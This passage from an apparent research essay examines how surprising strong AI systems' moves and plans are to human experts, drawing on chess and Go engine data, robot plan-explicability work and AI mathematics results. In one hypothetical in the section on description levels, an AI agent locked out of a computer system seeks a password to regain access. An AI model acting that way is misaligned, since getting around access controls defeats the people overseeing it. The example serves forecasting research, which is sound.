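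Critics of the chess comparison also ask whether an advanced AI would compete with humanity at all, whether many AI systems would act as a single player, and what would count as winning. Chess ratings provide no evidence on these questions because the rules of chess fix the answers in advance.

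## What game records show as engines get stronger and experts learn from them

Plotting surprise against strength requires the probability that experts gave each engine move. Many published studies report a simpler measure, an engine's move-matching accuracy, or match rate, which is how often it chooses the move a human played. Researchers have measured match rates for several series of increasingly strong engines, which gives some evidence on whether surprise rises, levels off or falls with strength.

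### What a match rate implies about surprisal

Suppose an engine always plays the same move in a given position, and people of a certain rating play that move with probability h. The engine then has a chance of h of matching one of those people, so its match rate over many positions is the average of h. The average surprisal of its moves, for a forecaster who knows how often people play each move, is at least

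log₂(1/match rate).

A match rate of 46% implies an average of at least 1.1 bits, and a match rate of 35% implies at least 1.5 bits.

The actual average may be much higher. Suppose one engine always plays moves that 40% of people would play. In 40% of positions, another engine plays a move that everyone would play, and in the rest it plays a move that one person in 10,000 would play. Both engines have a match rate of 40%, but the average surprisal is 1.3 bits for the first and about 8 bits for the second. A series of engines could therefore have a constant match rate while the average surprisal of their moves rose sixfold.

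An engine can also have a low match rate without playing strangely. In the four-move position, two people who choose independently with probabilities of 60%, 30%, 9% and 1% will choose the same move only 46% of the time. An engine that matched 46% of human moves in such positions would agree with people as often as two people agree with each other.

### Stockfish and Leela

McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg measured match rates for Stockfish and Leela before introducing Maia. They weakened Stockfish by limiting how many half-moves ahead it searched, and took versions of Leela from different stages of its training. The ratings in Leela's version names use an internal scale and are not comparable with Lichess ratings. The table gives each version's highest match rate on any group of players, and how often it chose the same move as the Maia model for players rated 1100.

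| Engine version | Highest match rate with people | Players' rating at that rate | Agreement with Maia 1100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, depth 1 | 39.1% | 1900 | 43% |
| Stockfish, depth 5 | 35.4% | 1900 | 38% |
| Stockfish, depth 9 | 39.8% | 1900 | 41% |
| Stockfish, depth 11 | 40.6% | 1900 | 41% |
| Stockfish, depth 15 | 41.1% | 1900 | 42% |
| Leela 1000 | 26.3% | 1100 | 32% |
| Leela 1600 | 31.4% | 1100 | 39% |
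| Leela 2200 | 37.1% | 1100 | 48% |
| Leela 2700 | 40.2% | 1400 | 54% |
| Leela 3200 | 46.0% | 1900 | 57% |

Stockfish's match rates ranged from 33% to 41%. Its strongest versions predicted people best at almost every level of human skill, but the match rate did not rise steadily with depth. It was lower at depth 5 than at depth 1, and almost identical at depths 11, 13 and 15, although those versions differ considerably in strength.

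The last column compares engines of increasing strength with a single model that predicts human moves. A top-1 miss occurs when Leela and Maia 1100 choose different moves. The miss rate falls from 68% for the weakest Leela version to 43% for the strongest, and from 72% to 37% when Maia 1900 is the forecaster.

Most of this fall is irrelevant to Yudkowsky's claim, which concerns players stronger than the forecaster. Leela's early versions were hard to predict because they were weak and played almost at random. They belong on the left side of the U-shaped curve described in the previous section. Among the stronger versions, agreement with Maia 1100 rose only from 54% to 57% for Leela and from 41% to 42% for Stockfish. These figures fit a level or slightly falling curve, but they don't show how improbable the missed moves were.

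The same data allow a rough check of Yampolskiy's suggestion that surprise grows in proportion to the difference in intelligence. If it does, strong engines should match the moves of weak players much less often than those of good players. Stockfish at depth 15 matched players rated 1900 only about 5 percentage points more often than players rated 1100. Leela 2700 matched about 40% of moves by players rated 1100, 1500 and 1900. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg conclude that Stockfish gets stronger in a way largely unrelated to how people improve. Weak players are also less consistent, which by itself lowers any engine's match rate with them, so the difference in strength may explain only part of the 5-point gap.

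### Go programs that taught themselves

Go provides longer series because self-taught programs improve from random to superhuman play in a single training run. *ELF OpenGo* (Tian, Ma and colleagues, 2019) describes an open-source engine from Facebook that reproduces AlphaZero's method. An early prototype won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. The researchers then trained a new model from scratch, in 1.5 million training steps, and repeatedly compared its predictions with the moves in 1,000 professional games from 2011 to 2015.

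The match rate reached about 46% after roughly 125,000 steps, or 8% of the training, and then barely changed while the model became much stronger, eventually passing the level of top professionals. The model was as strong as the prototype after about a million steps, and by the end of training it won 60% of their games.

This is the best evidence here for a level curve, but a match rate does not distinguish small disagreements from large ones. In the 54% of positions where the engine and the professional disagreed, the engine might have switched from the professionals' second choice to moves they would never consider. Tian and colleagues did not measure how likely professionals were to play the engine's preferred moves.

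DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero also learned without human games. In *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues trained one network to imitate people, using games from the KGS server, and trained others by self-play. They then tested all the networks on professional games. In the table below, a block is a group of layers in a network.

| Network | Professional moves matched | Error in predicting the winner |
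|---|---|---|
| Trained on human games, 20 blocks | 54.3% | 0.207 |
| Self-taught for 3 days, 20 blocks | 49.0% | 0.177 |
| Self-taught for 40 days, 40 blocks | 51.3% | 0.180 |

The self-taught player overtook the one trained on human games within 24 hours, although its network was worse at predicting professionals' moves. Silver and colleagues suggest that it may have been learning a qualitatively different strategy from people's. But the gap in prediction accuracy was a modest five percentage points, and the self-taught network still chose the professional's move about half the time, though it had not been trained on any human games.

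The 40-block network, the stronger of the two self-taught networks, matched professionals' choices slightly more often. By this measure, extra strength beyond the human level made the program play a little more like professionals. However, the 40-block network was both larger and trained for longer, so comparing only these two networks cannot show which change mattered.

The last column shows the error in predicting game outcomes, measured as the average squared difference between the predicted and actual result and scaled so that always predicting an even game scores 0.25. The self-taught networks predicted the winners of professional games better than the human-trained network did but predicted the moves worse, so judging positions and predicting human moves are separate skills, even when one network does both. (One sentence in the paper ranks the networks the other way on outcomes, but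 the figures here come from its table of errors.)

Averages also hide moves that a program adopts and later abandons. During its three days of training, AlphaGo Zero discovered several corner sequences that are common in professional play. After 47 hours, the one it played most often was an invasion, but it later preferred a previously unknown variation. An expert's surprise at its corner play would have fallen as it rediscovered human sequences and risen again as it abandoned them.

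A similar rediscovery occurred in chess. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero independently found all 12 openings that people had played more than 100,000 times in an online database, and played each of them frequently in training. This is weaker evidence of convergence than it looks, because self-play programs of this type deliberately vary their opening moves and so play an opening fairly often even when they slightly prefer another.

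A cruder statistic suggests that AlphaGo departed further from ordinary play than professionals had. *Very simple statistical evidence that AlphaGo has exceeded human limits* (2020) measures the distance between consecutive moves. Professionals play far from the previous move more often than ordinary online players do. Practically none of 10,000 random samples of 55 professional games each showed the pattern of distances found in AlphaGo's games. This fits Hsueh and Ikeda's finding that people tend to answer close to the last move. But the comparison covers only one engine, and distance is a poor substitute for probability, since an expert may expect a move on the other side of the board.

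### The strongest human players are not the hardest to predict

Human ratings provide another series of increasing strength. Monroe and colleagues had left open whether Maia-3's accuracy falls for players rated above about 2600 because the best players are less predictable or because the model is too weak. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) tested this by combining Maia-3 with Stockfish's calculations. Carlson's program has Stockfish evaluate Maia-3's 16 most probable moves, then passes the evaluations to a small network that adjusts Maia-3's probabilities. The network was trained on human games, so it learns how often strong players find the moves that Stockfish rates highly instead of assuming that they always play the best one.

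The table converts Carlson's results from natural logarithms to bits.

| Players' Lichess rating | Average surprisal, Maia-3 alone | Average surprisal with engine evaluations | Accuracy, Maia-3 alone | Accuracy with engine evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2500 and above | 1.58 bits | 1.54 bits | 62.0% | 62.8% |
| 2800 and above | 1.66 bits | 1.54 bits | 60.6% | 63.0% |
| 3000 and above | 1.68 bits | 1.31 bits | 61.1% | 68.2% |

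When Maia-3 alone predicts the moves, surprisal rises slightly with the players' strength. When the version that can calculate predicts the same moves, surprisal falls with strength, and the strongest players are the easiest to predict. The direction of the trend therefore depends on how well the forecaster plays chess, which supports the explanation that Maia-3 alone is too weak to predict the best players. The result also fits the idea that surprise depends on the difference in strength between player and forecaster, although the players here are people.

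Carlson's additional training games explain only part of its improvement over Maia-3. A version trained on the same data without engine evaluations improved by only about half a percent. The evaluations helped most when Maia-3's top prediction was a tactical mistake and the player instead made Stockfish's top move. Players rated above 3000 avoided such mistakes 83% of the time.

These results call for caution because the top group contains only 105 players and Carlson trained each model once. He removed accounts that Lichess labels as engines or has flagged for breaking its rules, but some cheaters probably remain. A forecaster that uses Stockfish would predict their moves unusually well, which would exaggerate the fall in the last row.

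Maia-3 overstates how surprising an engine's moves are to top players. Those moves are mostly ones that a strong search rates highly, and Maia-3 gives such moves too little probability when it forecasts top players. If it gives an engine's move a 5% chance when the best players would find it 20% of the time, it assigns the move a surprisal of 4.3 bits instead of 2.3. The error is probably larger for slow games. Among players rated above 3000, using engine evaluations reduced the average surprisal by 18% in blitz and by 32% in rapid games, which were not in Maia-3's training data.

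Online games are also a flawed record of human play because engines make some of the moves. When Carlson checked the accounts in his raw data, he found that engines and flagged accounts made 76–98% of the moves by players rated above 3000, and 59–77% of those by players rated between 2900 and 3000. A human-move model trained on such games without filtering out these accounts would learn largely from engines, and engine moves would then look unsurprising.

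### Strength gained by staying close to human play

Programmers can partly choose how strange an engine's moves will be. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob and colleagues (2022) penalised a search for departing from a model of human moves. In chess and Go, the resulting engines were stronger than the human-move model and better at predicting the moves of strong human players. Monroe and colleagues describe the improvement in prediction as slight.

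The idea is easiest to see in a simplified version. Let Q(m) be the winning chance after move m according to the search, and let h(m) be the human probability of that move. The program chooses its policy π to maximise

Σ π(m) Q(m) − λ × D(π‖h),

where D is the KL divergence in bits and λ sets the price of each bit. The solution is to make π(m) proportional to

h(m) × 2^(Q(m)/λ).

In the four-move position, suppose λ is 0.1 and the search finds that the people's second choice has a winning chance 0.2 higher than the other three moves, which all have the same chance. The program multiplies the second choice's weight by 2² = 4 and, after rescaling, plays it 63% of the time instead of 30%. If the 1% move has that advantage instead, the program plays it only 4% of the time. The 1% move would need an advantage of 0.59 to become as likely as the people's favourite.

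Such a program improves mainly by choosing better among moves that people already consider. Strong players do the same when they reject a tempting move after calculating, which may be why the penalised search predicts them well. Playing strength can therefore rise without making play much more surprising. A heavy penalty on unusual moves must eventually rule out some good ones, so the result does not show that the strongest possible play looks human. But a surprise curve for one family of engines may reflect their design as much as strength in general.

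### Scoring successive engines with one human-move model

Scoring successive versions of one engine with a single, fixed human-move model would settle more of this. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg's comparison with Maia comes close, but it records only whether the engine's top choice matches Maia's, and only in positions from human games. It leaves out the probability that Maia gave to each engine move.

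A version in Go could use the ELF OpenGo release, which according to Facebook AI Research (2019) includes 1,500 intermediate models and the 20 million self-play games they generated. A researcher could pick ten models and have each choose a move in the same 10,000 positions. KataGo's human network, set to professionals of 2015, would supply the probability that a professional would play each chosen move. The models should be ordered by their results against fixed opponents, because training time is an unreliable guide to strength. Tian and colleagues found that the model's strength varied considerably during training, and one of their rating methods showed it getting worse between steps 300,000 and 400,000.

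Because the match rate for these models stayed near 46%, the experiment would show what happened in the other positions. Suppose the moves that matched the professional's averaged 0.7 bits throughout. If an early model's other moves had a typical human probability of 10%, its overall average would be about 2.1 bits. If a later model's other moves had a typical probability of 1%, its average would be about 3.9 bits, so surprisal would have nearly doubled with no change in the match rate. If the overall average stayed the same from model to model, the level curve would have much better support.

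As in the study of human experts, the researcher should repeat the scoring on positions from the models' own games, using the same positions for every model. A program like Carlson's, which corrects the human network's probabilities by calculation, would reduce the network's errors in these unfamiliar positions if the researcher fits the correction only to human moves.

The researcher could use the final ELF model for the series that varies only the amount of search. Tian and colleagues found that doubling the number of simulations added roughly 200 Elo points, although Black gained less than White and almost nothing at the highest settings. Five doublings would cover a wide range of strength.

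Comparing consecutive releases of a chess engine would be a poor test. Monroe and colleagues note that major releases rarely gain more than 50 Elo points. If surprisal rose by 0.1 bits for every 400 points, a 50-point gain would add 0.0125 bits. With a standard deviation of 3 bits, a researcher would need about 450,000 positions for an 80% chance of detecting that increase. The researcher would need about 7,000 positions for the same chance of detecting the difference between versions 400 points apart.

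Carlson's work also gives a reason to keep Maia-3's rating setting at about 2500. The model's training grouped all games above 2600 together and gave them no more weight than any single 100-point band below. In one middlegame position, raising the players' ratings to 3200 cut the probability of the top move from 65% to 27%. Carlson argues that the training data cannot justify such a change. A researcher who used the 3200 setting could mistake this instability in Maia-3 for a property of the engine.

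### Professionals before and after superhuman engines

Even a perfect model of human moves describes how people play only at a particular time. After the four grandmasters studied AlphaZero's solutions, they found more of its moves, and the whole profession has had years to do the same. An official of the Korea Baduk Association told Facebook AI Research that almost every competitive professional in Korea had used ELF OpenGo to analyse games.

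Facebook AI Research applied the engine to 87,000 professional games played between 1700 and 2018. In the middle of the game, from move 60 to move 120, the share of human moves that matched the engine's recommendation tended to rise over the three centuries and jumped in 2016, the year AlphaGo played Lee Sedol. The researchers say the timing fits the belief that AI improved professional play, but the correlation is not conclusive because people may have improved for some other reason.

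The jump came a little early for learning from engines to explain all of it. Professionals in 2016 had few superhuman games to study and no open-source superhuman engine to use, since Leela Zero did not appear until 2017 and ELF OpenGo followed in 2018. Agreement can also change without engines. Over the career of Honinbo Shusaku, a nineteenth-century Japanese professional, agreement with ELF OpenGo rose in his middlegame play and fell in his opening play.

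In *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision-Making by Increasing Novelty* (2023), Shin, Kim and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves by professional Go players from 1950 to 2021. To measure a move's quality, they had a superhuman program estimate the winning chance after that move and after the program's own choice, then compared the two. They counted a move as novel if it had not occurred before in their records.

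Professionals made significantly better decisions after superhuman programs arrived. Novel moves also became more common and more closely associated with high quality. Shin and colleagues suggest that the programs prompted players to abandon traditional strategies and explore. Like the ELF records, this evidence comes from comparing periods, not from an experiment, so it can't rule out other causes. The rise in novel moves also doesn't show that surprising moves became more common, since other professionals may have studied the same engine analysis.

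Carlson measured how the change affects forecasts in Go. He used KataGo's human network to predict professional games from 2014–15 and from 2025, matching the network's date setting to each period as closely as possible.

| Professional games | Moves tested | Accuracy | Average surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–15 | 13,158 | 52.1% | 2.28 bits |
| 2025 | 13,625 | 55.5% | 2.09 bits |

Recent professionals' moves were easier to predict by about 0.2 bits per move on average, even though the network's latest date setting was 2023. The two samples contain different players and games, so the period may not explain the whole difference. But the difference is large enough to matter, because it is more than twice the smallest difference that a test with 10,000 positions could detect between two engines.

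Before AlphaGo played Lee Sedol, professionals were already finding moves by calculation that the human network missed, so they need not have learned all of their engine-like moves from engines. Carlson gave the human network a KataGo search's evaluations, as he had done with Stockfish in chess. The evaluations reduced the surprisal of professional moves by 1.8% for 2014–15 and 2.2% for 2025, a difference within the margin of error. They made practically no difference for strong amateurs, although Carlson used a less thorough search for their games.

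Changes in what experts know can make newer engines seem less surprising than older ones when the reverse is true for any fixed group of experts. Suppose a new engine's moves are 0.3 bits more surprising than an old engine's to any such group, but between the two releases experts learn enough to reduce their surprise at both engines by 0.5 bits. If a researcher scores each engine with a model of experts from its own time, the new engine will score 0.2 bits lower than the old one. If the researcher scores both with the same model, it will score 0.3 bits higher.

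Learning can also make some moves more surprising. If professionals abandon an old opening because engines rate it poorly, a later engine that revives the opening will surprise them more than it would have surprised earlier professionals. If professionals agree more with each other, the entropy of the forecast falls, so a move with the same surprisal has a higher excess.

Every surprise score therefore needs the forecaster's date as well as the engine's name. Scoring the same moves with forecasters from two dates can also show how much experts have learned. Suppose a model trained on games from before 2016 gives a 2016 engine's moves an average surprise of 3.0 bits, and a 2025 model gives them 2.6. Because the moves are the same, the drop of 0.4 bits is an estimate of how much experts have learned to expect them, provided the two models are equally accurate on human games of their own periods.

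## Measuring surprise in plans and in AI agents outside board games

Every measure so far has relied on a list of the legal moves in each position, which the rules of chess and Go provide. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Nobody can list everything it might do next. Two agents can do the same job through different steps, so researchers have to decide which plans count as the same before they can measure how surprising a plan was.

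### Why adding up the steps fails

The surprisals of a plan's steps add up, like those of a game's moves, but the total includes differences that don't matter. Suppose an assistant program has six errands to do in any order. An expert correctly predicts all six but has no view about their order, so he gives each of the 720 possible orders the same probability. Whichever order the program chooses has a surprisal of log₂ 720 ≈ 9.5 bits. That is more than the 6.64 bits of the 1% move in the four-move position, even though the expert predicted everything that mattered.

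Adding up the surprise of each step can make an ordinary plan look surprising. If an agent can copy a file with any of 20 equivalent, equally likely commands, each copy adds 4.3 bits, even though the choice of command doesn't change the strategy. Long plans also get high totals. A hundred routine steps at 0.2 bits each total 20 bits, more than the 13.3 bits usually quoted for AlphaGo's move 37.

In principle, subtracting the entropy would remove all three effects, because the expert expected to be unsure about the order, the commands and the details of routine steps. But calculating the entropy requires a probability for every possible step, and no expert could supply all these probabilities for a program that can type anything.

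### Distances between plans

Researchers in automated planning, the branch of AI in which programs work out sequences of actions, avoid this problem by comparing a whole plan with the one people expected. They call a plan explicable if it matches the observer's expectations. Zhang, Sreedharan and colleagues (2015), in *Plan Explicability and Predictability for Robot Task Planning*, give the example of a robot that has to darken a room. It could close the blinds, switch off the lights or break the bulbs, and breaking the bulbs might be cheapest for a robot that cannot easily move around. They want the robot to minimise

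cost(plan) + α × distance(plan, expected plan),

where α sets how much extra cost the robot should accept to stay close to what people expect. A researcher who studies surprise needs only the distance.

Kulkarni, Vadlamudi and colleagues (2016), in *Explicable Planning as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior*, use three distances, each of which runs from 0 to 1. The action distance compares the sets of different actions in the two plans:

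1 − (number of actions in both plans) / (number of actions in either plan).

The causal-link distance applies the same formula to causal links. A causal link joins an action to a later one that needs its result, as putting down a cup needs somebody to have picked it up. The state-sequence distance compares the situations that the two plans produce after each step:

(1/n) × [d₁ + d₂ + … + dₘ + (n − m)].

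Here n and m are the lengths of the longer and shorter plans. The difference dₖ is the number of facts true in only one of the two situations after step k, divided by the number true in at least one. Each step of the longer plan with no counterpart in the shorter one counts as a difference of 1.

One of their test robots delivers cups and electronic devices in an office. Suppose it has to take a device and a cup of coffee from the kitchen to a desk. People expect two trips, so that the coffee cannot spill on the device:

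- *Expected plan:* pick up the device, go to the desk, put down the device, return to the kitchen, pick up the cup, go to the desk, put down the cup.
- *Robot's plan:* pick up the device, pick up the cup, go to the desk, put down the device, put down the cup.

The expected plan has six different actions, because going to the desk occurs twice. The robot's plan has five, all of which are in the expected plan, so the action distance is 1 − 5/6 = 0.17. If another robot made two separate trips but went through reception each way, its plan would have eight different actions and share only four with the expected plan, so the distance would be 1 − 4/10 = 0.60.

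| Plan compared with the expected one | Action distance | Causal-link distance | State-sequence distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both items in one trip | 0.17 | 0.43 | 0.74 |
| Two trips through reception | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.69 |

The last column describes each situation by the positions of the robot, the device and the cup. Measured by actions and causal links, the harmless detour is much further from the expected plan than carrying coffee together with electronics. People would probably disagree, since participants in the delivery experiment gave some of the lowest scores to plans in which the robot stacked cups on devices.

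The action distance also ignores the order of actions, which can be the only difference that matters. In the other experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, a simulated car changes lanes in three sideways movements. In one plan, the car switches on its indicator before these movements, and in another it does so afterwards. The action distance between the plans is zero, but all 20 people questioned thought that the car should signal before changing lanes. The state-sequence distance is 0.75 if each situation is described by the car's position and indicator. *Order Matters* (2020) includes another measure that depends on order, the Levenshtein distance, which is the smallest number of edits needed to turn one plan into the other. Here it is two, one edit to delete the signal at the end and one to insert it at the start.

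Kulkarni and colleagues studied how people weigh these differences by asking people to label each action in a set of plans as explicable or not. They fitted models that predict the share of explicable actions from the three distances. A random forest, which averages many decision trees, explained 90% of the variation for the car and 75% for the delivery robot. A linear model explained only 54% and 31%, so no weighted sum of the distances matches people's judgements well. The random forest's figures measure how well it fitted the labels, and a random forest can fit 159 sets of labels closely but predict new ones less accurately.

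To measure surprise, these distances need to account for how likely experts thought each plan was. When people expect several plans, Kulkarni and colleagues use the distance to the nearest one, as does the planning book *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024). A plan that experts thought 1% likely would then count as no more surprising than one they thought 60% likely. The distances also need a human baseline. If two specialists' plans for the same task typically differ by 0.5, an agent's plan at a distance of 0.5 from each of them is not unusual.

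### Predictable and legible motion

Work on robot arms connects distance from expectation to probability. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, define predictable motion as motion that matches what an observer would expect, given the goal. They assume that the observer expects the most efficient motion, which has the lowest value of some cost C, such as the length of the path. The predictability of a motion ξ is

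exp(−C[ξ]),

and the observer's probability for ξ is proportional to this score. The surprisal of a motion is therefore C[ξ]/ln 2 plus a constant that is the same for every motion from the same start to the same goal. Each extra unit of cost adds 1.44 bits.

Legible motion lets the observer infer the goal quickly and confidently from the part of the motion seen so far. By Bayes' theorem,

P(goal | motion so far) ∝ P(motion so far | goal) × P(goal).

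A motion is predictable if an observer who knows the goal would expect it, and legible if an observer can infer the goal from it. Dragan and Srinivasa illustrate the difference with handwriting. People write a diary in their usual scrawl, which a friend would expect, but write more carefully when someone else has to read their writing.

Suppose a robot's hand can reach for a green object or a red one beside it, and an observer thinks both equally likely. Reaching directly for the green object takes the least effort, but halfway there the hand could still go to the red one, using only 0.2 units more effort in total than the best path to red. If we consider only the easiest way to finish each motion, the observer's probability for green is 55%. If the hand instead swings wide of the red object, it uses 2 units more effort than the best path to green, and going to red after the same start would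 take 4 units more in total than the best path to red. The probability for green rises to 88%, but the motion is 2.9 bits more surprising to someone who already knew the goal. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) found in experiments that making a robot's goal easier to infer can conflict with making its motion easier to predict.

Observers can find an AI agent's plan unsurprising without knowing the agent's goal, because an ordinary-looking plan can fit several goals. Researchers testing Yudkowsky's claim about unpredictable moves should therefore tell forecasters the goal.

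*A Bayesian Account of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (2020) extends predictability to a plan in progress, defining it as the probability an observer gives to the rest of the plan after seeing its beginning. A researcher could ask an expert for this probability at several points in the plan. If the expert gives the true continuation 5% at the start, 40% after a quarter of the plan and 90% halfway through, its surprisal falls from 4.3 bits to 1.3 and then to 0.15, which means the approach surprised the expert at first but the expert soon understood it. If the surprisal stayed high until the end, the expert never understood the approach.

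### How the level of description changes the answer

Zhang and colleagues assume that observers interpret the actions in a plan as parts of broader tasks rather than as a list of exact commands. In their example, a rover has to fill a storage area and observe two locations, and the observer has three labels for the rover's actions: collect, store and observe. The labels don't specify which resource the rover collects, because the observer may not care.

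After the rover loads a resource, the observer expects it to go to the storage area. It moves elsewhere, so he decides that it must be going to observe something. Then it returns to where it was, which he cannot explain. Zhang and colleagues measure explicability as the share of actions that the observer can assign to a task, here three of the first four. They measure predictability as the share of points in the plan at which he correctly guessed the next task. The first unexpected move lowers predictability but not explicability, because he could explain it once he saw it. People may therefore say afterwards that a plan made sense even though they failed to predict it.

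The choice of labels can decide whether a plan was foreseen. Suppose an agent finds itself locked out of a computer system. A security expert thinks there is a 70% chance that it will seek a password, a 20% chance that it will ask its user for access and a 10% chance that it will do something else. If it seeks a password, the surprisal is 0.5 bits. But if the expert can imagine 1,000 equally likely sequences of commands for doing so, the exact sequence has a surprisal of 10.5 bits. In general,

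surprisal of the exact plan = surprisal of the approach + surprisal of the details, given the approach.

A broad description never has higher surprisal than a narrower one that it covers. Anyone who chooses the level of description after seeing the plan can therefore make the plan look foreseen or astonishing. In this example, the prediction "it will seek a password" was correct, although nobody could have predicted the specific commands.

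The sensible level of detail for distinguishing plans depends on what the forecast is for. A defender would prepare differently for an agent that seeks a password than for one that asks its user, but perhaps not for two ways of seeking the same password. Plans that call for the same preparation can count as one approach. A researcher could also group plans automatically by distance. *Explicability?* (2018), a survey of this field, describes a similar method, which requires all the plans in a set to be within a chosen distance of one another. The researcher would still have to fix that distance before running the agent.

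### A procedure for open-ended plans

The protocol for asking experts about an engine's moves needs some additions when there is no list of moves.

1. Choose the tasks, the agent, its tools and the level of description. Tell the experts the agent's goal, and show them sample lists for unrelated tasks so that they describe approaches in similar detail.
2. Ask each expert to list approaches privately, give each a probability and assign the remainder to "none of these". Ask separately for the probability that the agent will succeed.
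3. Pool the lists, merge entries that differ only in wording, and ask every expert for new probabilities on the pooled list. Save both sets of forecasts before the agent starts.
4. Run the agent several times on each task, and have human specialists do the same tasks.
5. Rewrite all the plans in a common format. Judges who have not seen the forecasts, and do not know who made each plan, sort it into a listed approach or "none of these".
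6. Calculate the surprisal of the agent's and the specialists' approaches, using separate forecasts for each.

With a pooled list, an expert who puts 100% on "none of these" is wrong whenever the agent uses an approach that anybody listed. The remaining probability can't be divided evenly, as it is in chess, because nobody can count the approaches that no one has thought of. Paying experts a small amount for each listed approach that an agent or a specialist later uses would encourage them to fill the list.

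Scoring plans under "none of these" still misses some surprise. If an expert gives that option 30% and the agent does something nobody listed, the surprisal is only 1.7 bits, however strange the plan. The researcher should therefore report separately how often plans fall into this category. Suppose experts give it an average of 15% over 50 tasks, but judges put 20 of the 50 plans there. The experts expected 7.5 such plans, and the count would usually differ from that by only 2 or 3 by chance, so they overestimated how much of the agent's behaviour they could imagine.

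Judges may stretch a vague category to fit a plan the experts never considered. To measure this, the researcher can add a few plans that use unlisted approaches and count how many the judges recognize as unlisted. When judges disagree about a real plan, the researcher can average the surprisals of the categories they chose. If one judge picks an approach forecast at 60% and another picks one forecast at 10%, the average is 2.0 bits.

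This is expensive, and it cannot detect small effects. With 50 tasks and the standard deviation of 3 bits assumed for chess, the difference between the agent and the specialists would have to be about 1.2 bits for an 80% chance of detecting it. The tasks also lack a strong engine to measure the value gap, so they need another independent check, such as automatic tests for software or a formal check for a proof.

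### Language models as stand-ins for experts

A model that predicted experts' beliefs would let researchers score far more than 50 tasks. The closest thing to a test of this comes from automated science, where *AutoDiscovery* (Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that proposes hypotheses about a dataset, writes code to test them and searches for results that surprise a language model.

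The program measures belief by asking the language model 30 times whether a hypothesis is true, before and after showing it the test result. If k answers are "true" before the result and j after it, the estimated belief moves from

(1 + k)/32 to (1 + k + j)/62.

The program counts a result as surprising if belief crosses 0.5, and it measures the size of the change with Bayesian surprise. For example, with 24 "true" answers before the result and 3 after it, belief falls from 0.78 to 0.45, so the result counts as surprising.

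Agarwal and colleagues then checked whether people were surprised too. Three people rated each of 1,620 hypotheses on a slider from false to true. The results surprised people in 67% of cases when the program had searched for Bayesian surprise, but in only 11% when it had searched by asking the language model directly whether a hypothesis was surprising. Asking a language model whether it is surprised is therefore a poor substitute for measuring its beliefs before and after it sees the results.

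The 67% doesn't match the breakdown by familiarity with the subject, which gives 64%, 66% and 62%, because no weighted average of those can be 67%. The paper calls the raters domain experts, but they had a master's degree or doctorate in a broad technical field, and the researchers recruited them through the website Prolific. They typically spent about a minute on each hypothesis. They rated only hypotheses that had surprised the model, so the study doesn't show how often people are surprised when the model is not.

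A February 2026 update to the paper shows that the model does not hold on to earlier beliefs the way people tend to. It began with a belief of 0.96 that health strongly predicts lifespan. After it read 25 facts in favour and 25 against, its new answers gave 0.51, as if it had started with no view. The program's formula, which combines the answers from before and after, gave 0.74. The researchers also found that yes-or-no answers exaggerate moderate beliefs, so they replaced them with five options from "definitely false" to "definitely true".

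Another weakness is that the model judged each hypothesis as if it had learned nothing from the earlier ones. Agarwal, Adamson and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence-Informed LLM Beliefs for Continual Scientific Discovery*, gave a newer model the most relevant earlier findings before asking for its belief about each hypothesis. The average number of surprises in a run of 200 hypotheses fell from 85 to 53, a net drop of 37%. The earlier findings removed 53.5% of the original surprises but created new ones equal to 16% of the original number.

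They compared this with the judgement of specialists, who agreed that earlier findings would have been informative for 13 of 44 surprising hypotheses in neuroscience (30%) and 8 of 32 in social science (25%). These samples are too small to show whether the model learns too much from earlier findings or about the right amount. For agents, this means that a model standing in for the experts needs the same records of the agent's past behaviour as they have. Without them, it would rate a strategy the agent often uses as surprising every time.

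Judging how likely a hypothesis is to be true is also a different task from listing approaches and giving them probabilities. Before using a language model for the second task, a researcher would have to compare its forecasts with experts' forecasts on held-out tasks. The model's training data should end before the agent's plans became public, and the model should come from a different family than the agent. A closely related model may list the same unusual approaches, making the agent look more predictable than it is to people.

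### Mathematicians' expectations and AI proofs

Mathematics offers the clearest recent cases, because specialists can check a proof and often know how others have tried to solve the problem. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a 1946 conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that Erdős predicted the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. He thought arrangements like a square grid were about as good as possible, but the model found arrangements with more pairs.

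Thomas Bloom, who maintains a website of Erdős's problems, had ranked this one among his top ten. In the Indian Express article *AI solved an 80-year maths problem. Here’s why this matters beyond mathematics*, he says that he had thought a solution was a long way off and that, "like most people", he had expected a proof. He made the ranking before the result, but it contains no probability. He made the other remarks afterwards, and even if he remembers his expectations perfectly, the remarks don't give a surprisal. Someone who gave a disproof a 10% chance and someone who gave it 40% could both say that they had expected a proof, but their surprisals would be 3.3 and 1.3 bits. Expecting a proof is also a prediction about whether the conjecture was true, which is separate from predicting how the model would settle it.

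The method seems to have surprised people too. A mathematician quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* says that constructions from number theory are more relevant to such questions "than we suspected". Quanta Magazine calls the result innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, while Understanding AI argues that the model combined existing ideas and introduced no new technique. These accounts differ mainly in their level of description. In April 2026, it might have been a good forecast that the model would combine known tools from several fields, but the specific forecast that it would use algebraic number theory to beat the grid would have seemed far-fetched.

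*Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) collects mathematicians' reactions. After hearing the news, one contributor "spent the evening adjusting my world view". This is Bayesian surprise, but the contributor revised beliefs about what AI can do and how long mathematicians will be needed, not about how to solve the problem.

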